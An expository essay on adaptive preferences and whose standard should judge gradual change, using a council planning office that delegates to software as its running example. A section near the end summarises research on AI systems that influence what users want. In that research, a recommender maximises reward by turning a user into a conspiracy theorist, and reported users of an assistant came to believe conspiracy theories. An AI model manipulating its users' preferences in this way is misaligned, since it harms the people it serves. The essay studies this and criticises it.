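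Under his Theorem 1, no improving sequence returns to its starting point if preferences are conservative and meet three other conditions: continuity, non-satiation and regularity. These conditions apply to baskets of infinitely divisible goods. Continuity means that a small enough change in the baskets or in someone's tastes doesn't overturn a clear preference. Non-satiation means that people always prefer more of every good. Regularity limits how tastes can differ. With two goods, a curve connects all the baskets that a person finds equally good. For two different tastes, the curves through the same basket must either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more goods, he also assumes that if people can improve from basket x to basket z by way of y, they can do so by way of some mixture of x and z.

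The theorem does not apply to the council's circle because the council has only three separate options, with no intermediate ones such as a mixture of officers and consultants.

The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for cases in which scores can represent people's preferences. Let U₀(x₁) be the score that people used to x₀ give to x₁, and so on. The proof assumes that each condition gets its highest score, or ties for it, from the people used to it. For an improving sequence from x₀ to x₁ to x₂, this gives

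U₀(x₀) < U₀(x₁) ≤ U₁(x₁) < U₁(x₂) ≤ U₂(x₂)

The strict inequalities hold because people approve each step, and the others follow from the assumption. The score people give their own condition therefore rises with every step. If the sequence returned to x₀, the score at x₀ would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. This proof doesn't require divisible goods.

The invented scores for the planning office satisfy the assumption. D0 scores highest under E0, D1 under E0 and E1 equally, D2 under E1 and E2 equally, and D3 under E3. People score their own condition at 50, 60, 65 and 75, so no series of improvements can lead from D3 back to D0. Yet under E0, D3 scores 20 and ranks last.

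The proof compares one evaluator's points with another's, though nothing in the table shows that they measure the same thing. The conclusion still holds because it concerns only rankings. If at least one set of numbers fits the rankings and satisfies the assumption, there can be no loop, even if the numbers measure nothing. Therefore, no set of numbers could both fit the council's circle and satisfy the assumption.

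A loop becomes possible in the earlier variant where E2 reflects nostalgia for D0 and scores it at 75 instead of 35. The assumption fails because E2 scores D0 higher than E0 does. If the office allowed a return, it could go from D0 to D1 to D2 and back to D0, with approval at every step.

In the original scores, the office doesn't loop back to an earlier condition because its officers have stopped missing what they gave up, which is also why their approval was suspect. A loop would show that the approvals don't add up to progress, but a path without one can still end in a bad condition if people come to like each condition once they are in it.

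### A fixed ranking of what people can reach

Theorem 2 runs in the other direction. Suppose that improving sequences never loop, and that what people eventually choose on a given budget doesn't depend on the tastes they started with. If preferences also satisfy continuity and non-satiation, there is a fixed ranking V with the following property:

V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improving sequence leads from x to y

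It also follows that preferences are conservative. Von Weizsäcker (2014) sums up the two theorems in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* by saying that improving sequences never loop if and only if preferences are adaptive in his sense. V stays the same while people's preferences change, so it seems to be the stable measuring rod he was looking for.

One can see what V measures in a special case of his example with two goods. For the planning office, let the goods be speed, S, and human attention, A. People used to S and A judge any other combination, S′ and A′, by the sum

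S/S′ + A/A′

where a lower number is better. Their own condition always comes to 2. Halving either good adds 1 to the sum, however much of it they had.

Suppose that each step doubles speed and cuts human attention by 30%. For the people deciding on one step, the sum is 1/2 + 1/0.7, or about 1.93, which is below 2, so they approve. The next group faces the same choice from its own starting point and approves too.

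| Condition | Speed | Attention | Speed × attention | E0's sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |
| D1 | 2 | 70 | 140 | 1.93 |
| D2 | 4 | 49 | 196 | 2.29 |
| D3 | 8 | 34.3 | 274.4 | 3.04 |

Here V ranks conditions by speed multiplied by attention. If two positive fractions add to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so S′ × A′ is larger than S × A. Every approved step therefore raises V, and the office can never return to where it began. These preferences also meet all the conditions of Theorem 1, but V ranks D3 first, while E0 ranks it last.

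The process in the example can continue past D3. After ten such steps, applicants get less than 3% of the human attention they got in D0. Officers have approved every step, and V is almost 29 times its starting value.

If each proposal had instead doubled attention and cut speed by 30%, the officers would have approved those steps too. After three of them, speed would be 0.343 and attention 800. V ranks this condition level with D3, and the two are equally bad under E0. The office can therefore reach either extreme through a series of improvements, depending on which steps somebody proposes.

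### From reachable to better

Von Weizsäcker needs another assumption to infer that y is better from the fact that people can reach y by improvements. Under his Improvement Axiom, people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, if both start from the same condition with the preferences it induces. The axiom applies only if people expect improving sequences not to loop, an expectation that Theorem 1 allows.

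*The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) uses a rising income as its motivating case. If someone's income goes up while prices stay the same, it seems reasonable to call this an improvement, however their tastes may change. Von Weizsäcker considers this a weak assumption, and he makes no other comparison of conditions across different preferences. Some economists instead give people a fixed set of preferences about which preferences to have, but he thinks this just brings fixed preferences back.

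E0 could coherently reject the axiom. Suppose E0 adds up its own scores over four periods. Staying in D0 is worth 4 × 50 = 200, while passing through D0, D1, D2 and D3 is worth 50 + 60 + 45 + 20 = 175. The gap grows with every further period in D3. E0 would prefer the improving sequence only if it gave weight to what later officers will want. Giving weight to their preferences may be sensible if the disagreement is over office furniture, but it is harder to ask this of someone who believes that a named person should be accountable for a contested permit.

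Vanberg objects that the axiom fails for alcohol and tobacco. Preference conservatism describes these habits well, since people who smoke come to like smoking more. But someone who foresaw the whole path might well refuse to start, even if every cigarette would seem worth having at the time.

Von Weizsäcker discusses smoking as a case of getting stuck. A smoker may prefer smoking to any small change, although a series of improvements would lead to a better life without cigarettes. The smoker may need outside help to follow that series. If cigarette advertising got the smoker stuck by changing their tastes, von Weizsäcker considers the advertising illegitimate.

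This covers only some smokers. If a person takes up smoking through a series of steps that each seem like an improvement, V ranks smoking above not smoking. Since improving sequences can't loop, no series of improvements then leads back to not smoking. Under the theory, this smoker's path would count as progress, and that is the case Vanberg has in mind.

Vanberg also points out that the axiom applies to whole sequences, whereas V ranks single conditions. A person might prefer a sequence for the good years along the way and still think its last condition worse than its first. An employee might accept three years of rising pay in a job they expect to hate by the end. So economists who use V to say that D3 is better than D0 also need the principle that the end of a preferred sequence is better than its beginning, even if the person disagrees at the beginning. Vanberg thinks the theory leaves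 this principle implicit.

With that principle, the theory could justify coercion. If V shows what is truly better for people, then E0 is wrong to reject D3. E0 would agree to reach D3 gradually but not all at once, so an adviser might recommend imposing it straight away, much as a parent makes a child practise the piano. Vanberg contrasts this with a kind of individualism that respects people's choices whether or not those choices serve their true interests. Someone who holds that view doesn't need a single correct ranking, and it doesn't matter to them whether preferences are conservative.

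Von Weizsäcker's own commitments are a reason not to impose D3. *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) argues that preferences matter because they bring freedom of action into economics, and that a society of free citizens needs a welfare economics based on them. His earlier work also describes a way to overcome resistance to change without forcing anyone. An entrepreneur can launch a product that most people would have voted against. Nobody has to buy it, but people may come to want it once it is on sale. He gives Steve Jobs's products at Apple as an example.

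This answer works less well for a public office. People applying for a loft conversion can't go to another council that still employs people to decide, so if their council adopts D3, every applicant there gets D3.

Von Weizsäcker also criticizes people who refuse a step because of where it may lead. Suppose a majority likes a proposal but votes against it, expecting citizens' preferences to change and lead to a result that the majority dislikes now. He calls this "implicit paternalism" and thinks it goes against the spirit of a free society, though he expects it to happen. By this reasoning, E0 should not reject a drafting tool just because it might lead to D3.

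The charge has some force, since judging by E0 would mean deciding for people who may be happy with D3. But approving D1 also decides for them if it leads them to want D3 and leaves them unable to return. Von Weizsäcker's argument also assumes a system of rights in which people who change what they do gain at least as much as everyone else loses. He concedes that no real society fully achieves this. The assumption may fail in an office where officers save time but applicants lose a fair hearing.

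### Do the assumptions fit delegation?

Theorem 1 applies to divisible goods, and von Weizsäcker says in his 2005 paper that the result doesn't simply carry over to whole-number quantities. Some parts of delegation come close to his model, since an office can vary the share of cases that software decides or the minutes an officer spends on each. But whether a named person answers for a contested permit is a yes-or-no matter. For separate arrangements like D0 and D3, the theorem doesn't rule out a loop, so one would have to check the short proof's assumption or look at the rankings themselves.

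Delegation also differs from a rising income. The Improvement Axiom is plausible when income rises partly because a richer person can still buy everything they used to buy, if prices stay the same. If they buy something else instead, they have turned down something they could have had. In D3, the officers can't choose D0 on an ordinary working day, so their not choosing it is much weaker evidence of what they want.

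When officers can lose skill between votes, approval at each step is a weaker condition than the one von Weizsäcker's theorems use. In his more realistic model, time runs continuously, and an improving sequence must never get worse by the preferences people have at that moment. An office checks for improvement only when it votes. In the earlier example of officers who fall out of practice, sound decisions drop from 93 to 76 per 100 cases between the votes for D1 and D2. Both votes are correct, but the path is not an improving sequence because of that drop.

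Under the theory, D0 with officers out of practice is also a different condition from the original D0, so an office could return to its old way of working, perform worse than before, and not count as having gone in a loop.

Theorem 2 requires that people end up in the same place whatever tastes they start with. Von Weizsäcker doubts that this always holds. The British, Germans and Swiss pay for health care in different ways, and he thinks each country strongly prefers its own system. He suspects that V ranks the three systems differently, so two of the countries could improve by changing. But even if he is right, we couldn't tell which two from that or from surveys of people used to each system.

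Von Weizsäcker says that, with two goods, a fixed ranking still exists when the starting point matters. People may then get stuck in a condition that is better than anything close to it but worse than something further away. A supplier can exploit this by shifting customers' tastes just far enough that they settle in the worse condition. He suggests judging advertising by whether it keeps people in a condition they would otherwise have left for a better one. The same test could apply to a software company that offers a council two free years, if the officers' habits would otherwise have settled on an arrangement that V ranks higher.

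His main model also describes one person whose past consumption changes their preferences, whereas an office changes its staff. The Improvement Axiom requires a person to accept a path on which their preferences will change. When an officer retires from D0 and a newcomer wants D3, neither of them has both given up D0 and come to want D3.

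## Whose standard should decide

An officer who retires from D0 and a newcomer who wants D3 may never agree, but the council still has to run its planning office, so it needs a rule for deciding which evaluators' standards count and how much. Four simple rules, applied to the invented scores, give three different answers.

| Rule | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0's standard | 50 | 60 | 45 | 20 | D1 |
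| Equal average of all four standards | 37.5 | 51.25 | 58.75 | 51.25 | D2 |
| E3's standard | 20 | 35 | 60 | 75 | D3 |
| Diagonal view | 50 | 60 | 65 | 75 | D3 |

Bykvist's rule, the diagonal view, scores each condition by the attitudes of the people living in it. The software and the staff are the same in every row, so the choice of rule determines the verdict. None of the rules selects D0.

The average and the diagonal view also depend on comparing points across rows. If all of E0's scores were four times as high, E0's preferences would be the same, but the average would select D1 and the diagonal view would select D0.

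### The case for the first standard

E0 can still choose any of the four conditions, and delegation hasn't yet affected E0's judgment. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) retells a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit that supports giving such an evaluator the final decision.

Parfit imagines Pyotr, a young Russian count in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates. Pyotr is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it. He expects to lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that will hand over the land when his father dies and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. Anna promises to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he has become bourgeois and asks her to do so. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it, but Parfit holds that the older Pyotr is no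 longer, in the sense that matters morally, the man Anna made the promise to.

E0 could do something similar by adding a council rule that a named officer must decide every contested permit, and by making that rule hard to repeal. If E3 later asked for its repeal, whoever guards the rules would be in Anna's position.

But suppose the young Pyotr had been the greedy one. He makes Anna promise never to let him give the land away, then becomes a socialist. Few people would want her to hold him to that. Much of the original example's force seems to come from the peasants' claim to the land, not from which Pyotr came first. E0's rule would likewise have to rest on what the council owes to applicants and their neighbours.

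The choice of starting point is also a problem. D0 is itself the result of earlier changes, and the officers of 1950 might have found some of its habits appalling. If E0's standard has authority because it came first, the 1950 officers' standard has more. If it instead has authority because E0 is making the decision, that authority passes to E1's standard a few years later, when E1 is making the decision, and E1 approves D2.

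Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises a related difficulty for "resolute choice", the view that people should pick the plan they like best at the outset and then follow it to the letter. On this view, someone with a plan for their whole life could never rationally act on a new preference. Pettigrew doubts that the "dead hand of the past" should have so much control. Binding a later self also removes options, which many philosophers regard as a loss of autonomy. If the whole person is what matters, the loss may be acceptable, because that person is still directing their own life. That defence is weaker for an office, where the people who set the rule may never meet those it binds.

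### Respect for those who live with the result

By the time the office reaches D3, most of the D0 officers will have retired. It seems presumptuous for them to use a standard their successors don't share to dictate how those successors work.

Pettigrew describes two atheists who ask for a priest as they are dying. All his life, Bill has valued facing death without religion, but now he is terrified. Brenda converted after Michelangelo's *Pietà* moved her on a trip to the Vatican, then had a car accident on the way home. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still holds his old values and is merely tempted to act against them, whereas Brenda's values have changed and she may call the priest. If the officers of D3 are like Brenda, insisting on E0's standard would be like refusing her request.

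D3 also has the advantage of being the only condition in which people would choose to stay. People in each earlier condition would prefer the next one. A council tired of reorganising might value that stability, though adaptation would also make people content to stay.

E3 exists only if the office goes to D3, so E3 is an odd choice to judge that decision. Pettigrew's case of Deborah, adapted from Elizabeth Harman's work, shows how such a judge can go wrong. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She should wait, even though she knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait.

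Pettigrew argues that Deborah's later gladness rests on the wrong comparison. It compares the child she has with a child she never had, when she already loves the first. She should instead consider how much she would value each child if she had that child, together with what she wants now. She would love either child equally, and now she prefers to wait, so she should wait. Using E3 to score D3 at 75 and D1 at 35 repeats the comparison that misleads Deborah. The diagonal view avoids this by comparing E3's score of 75 for D3 with E1's score of 60 for D1. But it leaves out E0's evaluation of D3, and in Deborah's case her wish at the start decides the matter.

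Another weakness of E3's standard, shared by the diagonal view, is that it can reward making people easier to please. Pettigrew imagines someone who can either make an oppressive society a little better or learn to like it as it is. Suppose they would score the improved society at 6 both now and later. They score the oppressive one at 2 now, but would score it at 18 once they had adapted. By the adapted person's standard, or on the diagonal view applied to the end results, adapting scores higher, at 18 to 6. Pettigrew finds such a conclusion monstrous. One could give no weight to the scores of people who have come to value oppression, but that would leave milder cases, in which we might say only that someone had sold out.

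### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, who makes decisions on behalf of all the members and will soon hand over to a successor. The comparison applies almost literally to a planning office, which is a body whose members come and go.

The present self should choose the option with the highest value by this formula:

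value of an option = Σ (probability of history s, given the option) × (α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ)

A history describes how the world goes and how the person's values develop. U₁ is how much the self at the first time values that history, U₂ is how much the self at the second time does, and so on. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each history. The probabilities come from the present self alone. Pettigrew reasons that well-formed present beliefs already reflect what other selves know or could be expected to learn, whereas present wants don't reflect what other selves want.

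Take Aneri, who is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She currently likes having some freedom at work, so she scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5. Studies suggest that police training makes people value conformity more, and she expects that as a police officer she would score police work at 10. If she became a conservation officer, her values would stay the same. If she ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α and gives the rest to her future self, police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5. She should then join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71%.

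The equal average in the opening table simplifies Pettigrew's theory in two ways. It weights all evaluators equally, which Pettigrew does not require. It also lets every evaluator score every condition, even conditions where that evaluator would never exist, while Pettigrew counts only the selves who belong to the history in question. If the office stops at D1, for example, E2 and E3 never exist, so their scores would not count.

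Suppose the council looks at four periods of equal length and gives each the same weight. Each score represents the evaluator's view of a whole history that ends in that condition.

| The office stops at | Scores in the four periods | Average |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |
| D1 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| D2 | 45, 65, 65, 65 | 60 |
| D3 | 20, 40, 70, 75 | 51.25 |

D1 and D2 now tie. D2 was ahead in the simpler average because D1 scores low under E2 and E3, but nobody would rate it that low if the office had stopped at D1.

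The simpler average is therefore open to Bykvist's objection that adding up columns counts irrelevant attitudes. Pettigrew's rule does better, but on Bykvist's view E0's low score for D3 is irrelevant too, because it doesn't make anyone's years in D3 go worse. Anyone who accepts that view needs another reason to give E0's 20 any weight. One reason might be that E0 is the one who has to make the decision and answer for it.

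### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds hardly any rules that fix the weights, and the few he finds seem to him more like moral duties than demands of rationality. He instead offers three considerations that people can use when setting the weights.

Someone may owe something to a past self who made sacrifices. Blandine spent years practising music instead of seeing her friends, because she wanted to play in a band. Two weeks ago she lost that ambition and decided to study physics. Now she has offers from both a band and a university. Pettigrew thinks she may give her old ambition some weight, though many philosophers would tell her to ignore it. In the same way, a young woman might go to university partly because her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal to educate her, would have wanted it. By Pettigrew's reasoning, the officers of D3 might owe something to the officers of D0, who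 trained their successors and earned the public's trust.

People may also give more weight to selves who share their memories and beliefs, or whose values are close to their own. Equal weights would ignore both kinds of closeness. Pettigrew worries that people would then feel alienated from their own decisions, because a self fifty years away, with whom they have little in common, would count as much as their present self.

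The weights make a large difference in the planning office. Suppose E0 gives itself a weight of w and the rest to whoever lives in the condition where the office ends up. D1 then scores 60 and D3 scores 20w + 75(1 − w), or 75 − 55w. D1 wins if w is above 3/11, or about 27%, and D3 wins if w is below that. D2 never comes first, although it ranked first under the equal average.

It is hard to defend a public body giving people's values more weight the closer they are to its own. Pettigrew uses this kind of weighting for Fernando, who could commit a tenth of his pension to charity but expects to want the money for his children when he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit. The more strongly the older Fernando objects, the further his values are from the younger Fernando's, and the less weight they get. This stops a future self from winning merely by having extreme wants. But a council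 that followed the same principle would discount its successors' values in proportion to how much they disagreed with it. Although a person may be entitled to do that within one life, a council that did it to future residents would be close to counting only its supporters' votes.

Even with sensible weights, the method doesn't stop gradual delegation, because each evaluator can set the weights afresh. Suppose each evaluator gives half the weight to itself and half to the people in the final condition. E0 then scores D1 at 60, D2 at 55 and D3 at 47.5, so it stops at D1. E1 scores D1 at 60, D2 at 65 and D3 at 57.5, so it prefers D2. E2 then prefers D3, by 72.5 to 65. The office therefore moves from D0 to D3 while following Pettigrew's formula at every stage.

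Giving weight to past evaluators' standards could prevent this. If E2 keeps half the weight for itself and divides the other half between E0 and the final evaluator, the office stops at D2 once E0's share exceeds about 21% of the total. The debt to past officers therefore matters, because without it each new evaluator gives no weight to earlier standards.

Pettigrew accepts that people who reset their weights in this way can lose money by paying for one switch after another, as the council could in its circle of approvals. He denies that this makes them irrational, because they may never face such offers and no other set of preferences would do better in every situation. This is a fair defence of a person with changing tastes, but it is less reassuring for an office that does face one proposal after another, some from a supplier who profits when it accepts.

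### A clear answer that is wrong

Paul and Sunstein found that asking whether people are better off "as judged by themselves" may give no unique answer when a choice changes what they want. Pettigrew argues that the test can also give a clear answer that is wrong.

In one of his examples, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until a happily childless man agrees to adopt. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. If officials ask him only afterwards, their methods pass the test.

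An obvious fix is to require that the person prefer the outcome both before and after the change. In the Open for Debate post *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew explains why this can fail too. Bykvist's example of the city and the village shows the same problem. Suppose a woman scores parenthood at 9 and childless life at 8, but as a parent would score them at 2 and 1. A push towards parenthood passes the test because she prefers parenthood both times, yet it moves her from a life she values at 8 to one she values at 2. Pettigrew doesn't offer a replacement test.

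The weighted average handles this example better than the test does. If the woman gives equal weight to her present and future selves, parenthood is worth 5.5 and childless life is worth 8. But the average is a way for her to make her own decision, and it doesn't settle when a government may interfere. A ministry that chose the weights itself could pass off almost any policy as a benefit to future selves.

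### AI systems that change what people want

The same problem arises for an AI system that learns what people want and acts on it, because its actions may change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Researchers often describe a system's task using four components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores what happens. The paper replaces the single reward function with a separate one for each mental state a person could be in. An action can then change both the world and the reward function the person uses to score it.

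They call a task normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have. The planning office's task is normatively ambiguous because stopping at D1 is best under E0, while going to D3 is best under E3.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first time at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later time at +100. Over three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the total of Bob's scores will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this objective.

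The system could instead keep using Bob's initial reward function. If Bob starts using the system before he has seen any conspiracy theories, it will not show him any. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing them to him indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and it is the same problem as E0's arbitrary starting point. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's wishes at the first session could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

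Unlike the planning officers, Bob dislikes the first step, so a system that needed his approval for each step would never show him a conspiracy theory. Asking for consent would not protect the officers, because they approve every step.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system might pursue when preferences change. Each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Some are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Giving every evaluator in the planning office a veto shows how this happens. All four prefer D1 to D0, so the office could adopt the drafting tool, but E0 would block D2. A fifth evaluator who disliked D1 would block the drafting tool as well.

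Carroll and colleagues also point out that the numbers alone may not show which influence is acceptable. If Bob had been pushed towards exercise classes that he dreaded until he tried one, rather than towards conspiracy theories, the scores would be the same but the push would be welcome. The planning office's scores could also describe an office that once met in private and gradually opened its meetings to the public. E0 would rate the result very low, but most people today would agree with E3. A rule based only on the scores must give both offices the same verdict, so if they deserve different verdicts, it will be wrong about at least one.

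Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, therefore look for a standard outside anyone's current preferences. They propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For software that decides permits, the norms might include giving reasons and hearing the neighbours. Such norms wouldn't change each time officers got used to something new, and they would give applicants a say that none of the four evaluators' scores gives them. But people would have to revise them from time to time, and negotiators who have lived only with D3 may see no need for a person to answer for a contested decision. The proposal therefore slows the drift of standards but doesn't settle which generation's agreement should prevail.

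Work from 2026 has added real cases. *Who's in Charge?* describes Claude users who resemble Bob. They came to believe conspiracy theories and mostly rated those conversations well. The study's test of a preference model was reassuring about single replies, but it wouldn't detect the incentive in Bob's case, which appears only over several rounds because the first round brings a loss of 100. Großmann's "performative target shift" is the same problem for the norms of a whole society.

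### Voting on steps and voting on paths

So far each evaluator has had a single ranking, but E0 might be a council of people who disagree. Majority voting can then lead the council all the way to D3 even if nobody's standards change. Suppose three councillors have these fixed rankings.

| Councillor | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | D2 | D1 | D0 | D3 |
| Beth | D1 | D0 | D3 | D2 |
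| Carol | D0 | D3 | D2 | D1 |

Amir wants software to decide routine cases and people to decide hard ones. Beth wants people to decide every case, but if software must decide some, she thinks it should decide them all and treat everyone alike. Carol wants clear responsibility, so she dislikes arrangements that mix people and software, especially the one in which officers sign drafts they may not have read.

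The council votes on one step at a time. Amir and Beth vote for D1 over D0, Amir and Carol for D2 over D1, and Beth and Carol for D3 over D2. Every step passes by two votes to one, yet all three councillors prefer D0 to D3.

Each councillor has a consistent ranking, and none has adapted to anything. A record of only the council's decisions would look just like the record of an office whose standards had shifted. To tell the two apart, someone would have to know how each councillor voted and what each thought of the other pairs.

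Voting on the path would expose this problem, since D3 would lose to D0 by three votes to none. But no one proposes replacing D0 with D3, so the council never takes that vote. Whoever decides which proposals come up, and in what order, can therefore influence the outcome more than any single voter. A supplier with a new product each year may have some of that influence without sitting on the council.

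If standards shift as well, the outcome of a vote can depend on its date. On the invented scores, a vote on the whole path would reject D3 if held before the office had worked with D2, and approve it if held afterwards. The council would also have to decide who may vote. Officers and councillors can speak for themselves at the meeting, but many of the people who will apply for permits under D3 are still at school or live elsewhere.

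## Telling learning from drift

The most serious objection to the argument about shifting standards is that people often change their standards because they learn something. A council might put off its vote on the whole path until its officers have worked with D2, reasoning that they will know more by then. E0 has never watched the software decide ten thousand cases, and may be defending human decisions mainly because they are familiar. If E2 has learned that officers add less than E0 believed, E2's approval of D3 deserves more weight than E0's refusal.

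The objection is right about some cases. The council needs a way to distinguish those cases from drift, a change of standard that gives nobody a better reason to trust the later verdict.

### Signs that somebody has learned

Suppose E2 changed its mind because of figures on the software's accuracy. The council can show the same figures to officers elsewhere who still work as E0 did. If they change their minds too, the figures probably explain E2's change. If they don't, they may be stubborn, or they may object to something that accuracy doesn't affect, such as having nobody to answer for a contested permit.

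This test fails if the people who produced the figures have lost the skill to check, because a misleadingly low error rate will look as good under E0 as under E2.

Another test comes from John Stuart Mill, who would decide which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both and accepting the verdict of all or almost all of them. E0 is based only on D0, so it doesn't count as a competent judgment in Mill's sense. Newcomers to D3 aren't competent judges either, which leaves the longest-serving officers, who have worked in every condition.

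But those officers may no longer be able to do the work of D0. Mill saw a version of this problem. He thought that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily without use, and that people may then turn to lesser pleasures because they can't enjoy anything else. An officer who can no longer picture a street from a set of drawings is comparing D3 with a job they would now do badly. A competent judge would need to be able to do both jobs, and an office in D3 may not employ one.

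The council could also ask whether officers endorse the way they changed. One officer came to prefer D3 after reading audits and arguing with colleagues, and another after growing tired of reading drawings. The first has a better claim to have learned. Yet both judge the change by their present standard, and either may have lost a skill without noticing. It would help to ask E0 in advance which changes of mind it would trust. E0 might accept a change that came from a blind audit but not one that came from ten years without practice.

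Agreement among people who started with different standards is harder to dismiss as drift. If software enthusiasts and people who love D0 all come to the same view of D3 after working there, they may have discovered something about it, or working there may have changed them all in the same way.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and can reject both. On the same pair of unchanged models, individual voters became about 1.9 percentage points more likely each month to reject both answers. Newcomers shifted in the same direction. Their first recorded votes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to be rejections in August 2024 than in May 2023. The votes don't show whether people had raised their demands or got better at spotting flaws.

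Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people whose circumstances push them in opposite directions, such as officers in D3 and officers who still decide every case. If everyone consulted has stopped practising, their different starting points no longer help, because they have all lost the same skill.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Officers in D2 may expect to be glad of D3 once they have it, and conclude that they should approve it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this inference works. It often does, as when someone deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film realises that tomorrow they will be glad to have worked, and rightly stays home to write.

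A fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby. She would love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait. The parents of a deaf baby could predict that if they refuse an implant that would let the child hear, they will love the adult their child becomes and won't wish for a different one. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, but acknowledges that this is controversial.

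Harman denies that love must have clouded the young mother's later judgment. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the world that has her child in it. One might also object that she would have been glad either way, so the reasoning supports both choices. This shows that the reasoning is flawed but doesn't identify the flaw. It might even suggest that both choices are reasonable, when having a baby at fourteen isn't.

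Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, people who reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later should have it now, provided they won't by then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are always meant to be true and a later self who knows at least as much can serve as an expert. But what people can reasonably want depends partly on whom they love and who they have become. These things change, so a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now.

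Unlike the sour grapes criticism, this one doesn't require anything to be wrong with E3's preference. Even if E3 reasonably prefers D3, E0 may have no reason to aim for it.

Harman rejects the inference only in some cases. In the case of the paper, the person will be glad to have worked because working is the better choice. Expected gladness is therefore some evidence that a choice is better, unless something defeats that evidence. The gladness might be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

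To use this list, officers can ask themselves why they would be glad. If they would be glad because applicants get sound answers sooner, their gladness supports D3. Their gladness does not support D3 if they would be relying on an error rate from reviewers who miss most errors, or if they could no longer imagine deciding a case themselves.

Asking how glad they would be doesn't help. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. She would love that child, and would be far gladder to have had it than she would ever be to have decided against it.

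All this is harder to apply to an office because the clearest examples involve love for a particular person, which people don't feel for a permit system. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to assume that it holds in other cases. That removes a reason for trusting the inference in D2, but it doesn't show that the inference fails there. A closer match is Harman's example of someone who, if they joined the Army Reserves, would come to value the toughness and respect for authority they learned there. Harman thinks this inference is also bad, but concedes that it is less obviously bad.

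### A forecast and a memory

Comparing E0's verdict with E3's also raises a measurement problem, because E0's score for D3 is a forecast and E3's score for D0 is based on memory at best.

People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin call this projection bias in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). For example, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people who were not on dialysis predicted that life on it would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

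In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be either hungry or full. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

| When choosing | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If the choices of workers whose hunger would be the same at both times show what people really want, the figure for hungry workers who expected to be full later should have been 26%. It was 42%, about two thirds of the way from 78% to 26%. Everyone has been hungry and full thousands of times, so experience doesn't remove the bias.

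Loewenstein and colleagues describe a simple form of it with a number α between 0 and 1:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value by future tastes + α × value by present tastes

At α = 0 the forecast is correct, and at α = 1 people assume their tastes will never change. Suppose α is 0.4 and E0 is forecasting how E3 will score D3. E3 will give it 75 and E0 gives it 20, so E0 predicts 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 20 = 53. E0 expects the officers of D3 to be much less content than they will be.

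This undermines E0's refusal only if E0 refused because it thought the officers would be unhappy. It doesn't affect E0's belief that a named person should answer for a contested permit.

The same bias can lead E0 to approve a first step too readily. E0 likes D1 and intends to stop there. Once the office is in D1, E1 will score D1 at 60 and D2 at 65, and so will want to go on. But E0 scores D2 at 45 and predicts that E1 will score it at 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 45 = 57. Because 57 is below 60, E0 expects the office to stop at D1. Loewenstein and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of saving, where people get used to spending more and then save less than they had planned.

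Forecasts can also be too optimistic. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, patients with spinal cord injuries expected their rating of their own health to rise by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose by only 0.06.

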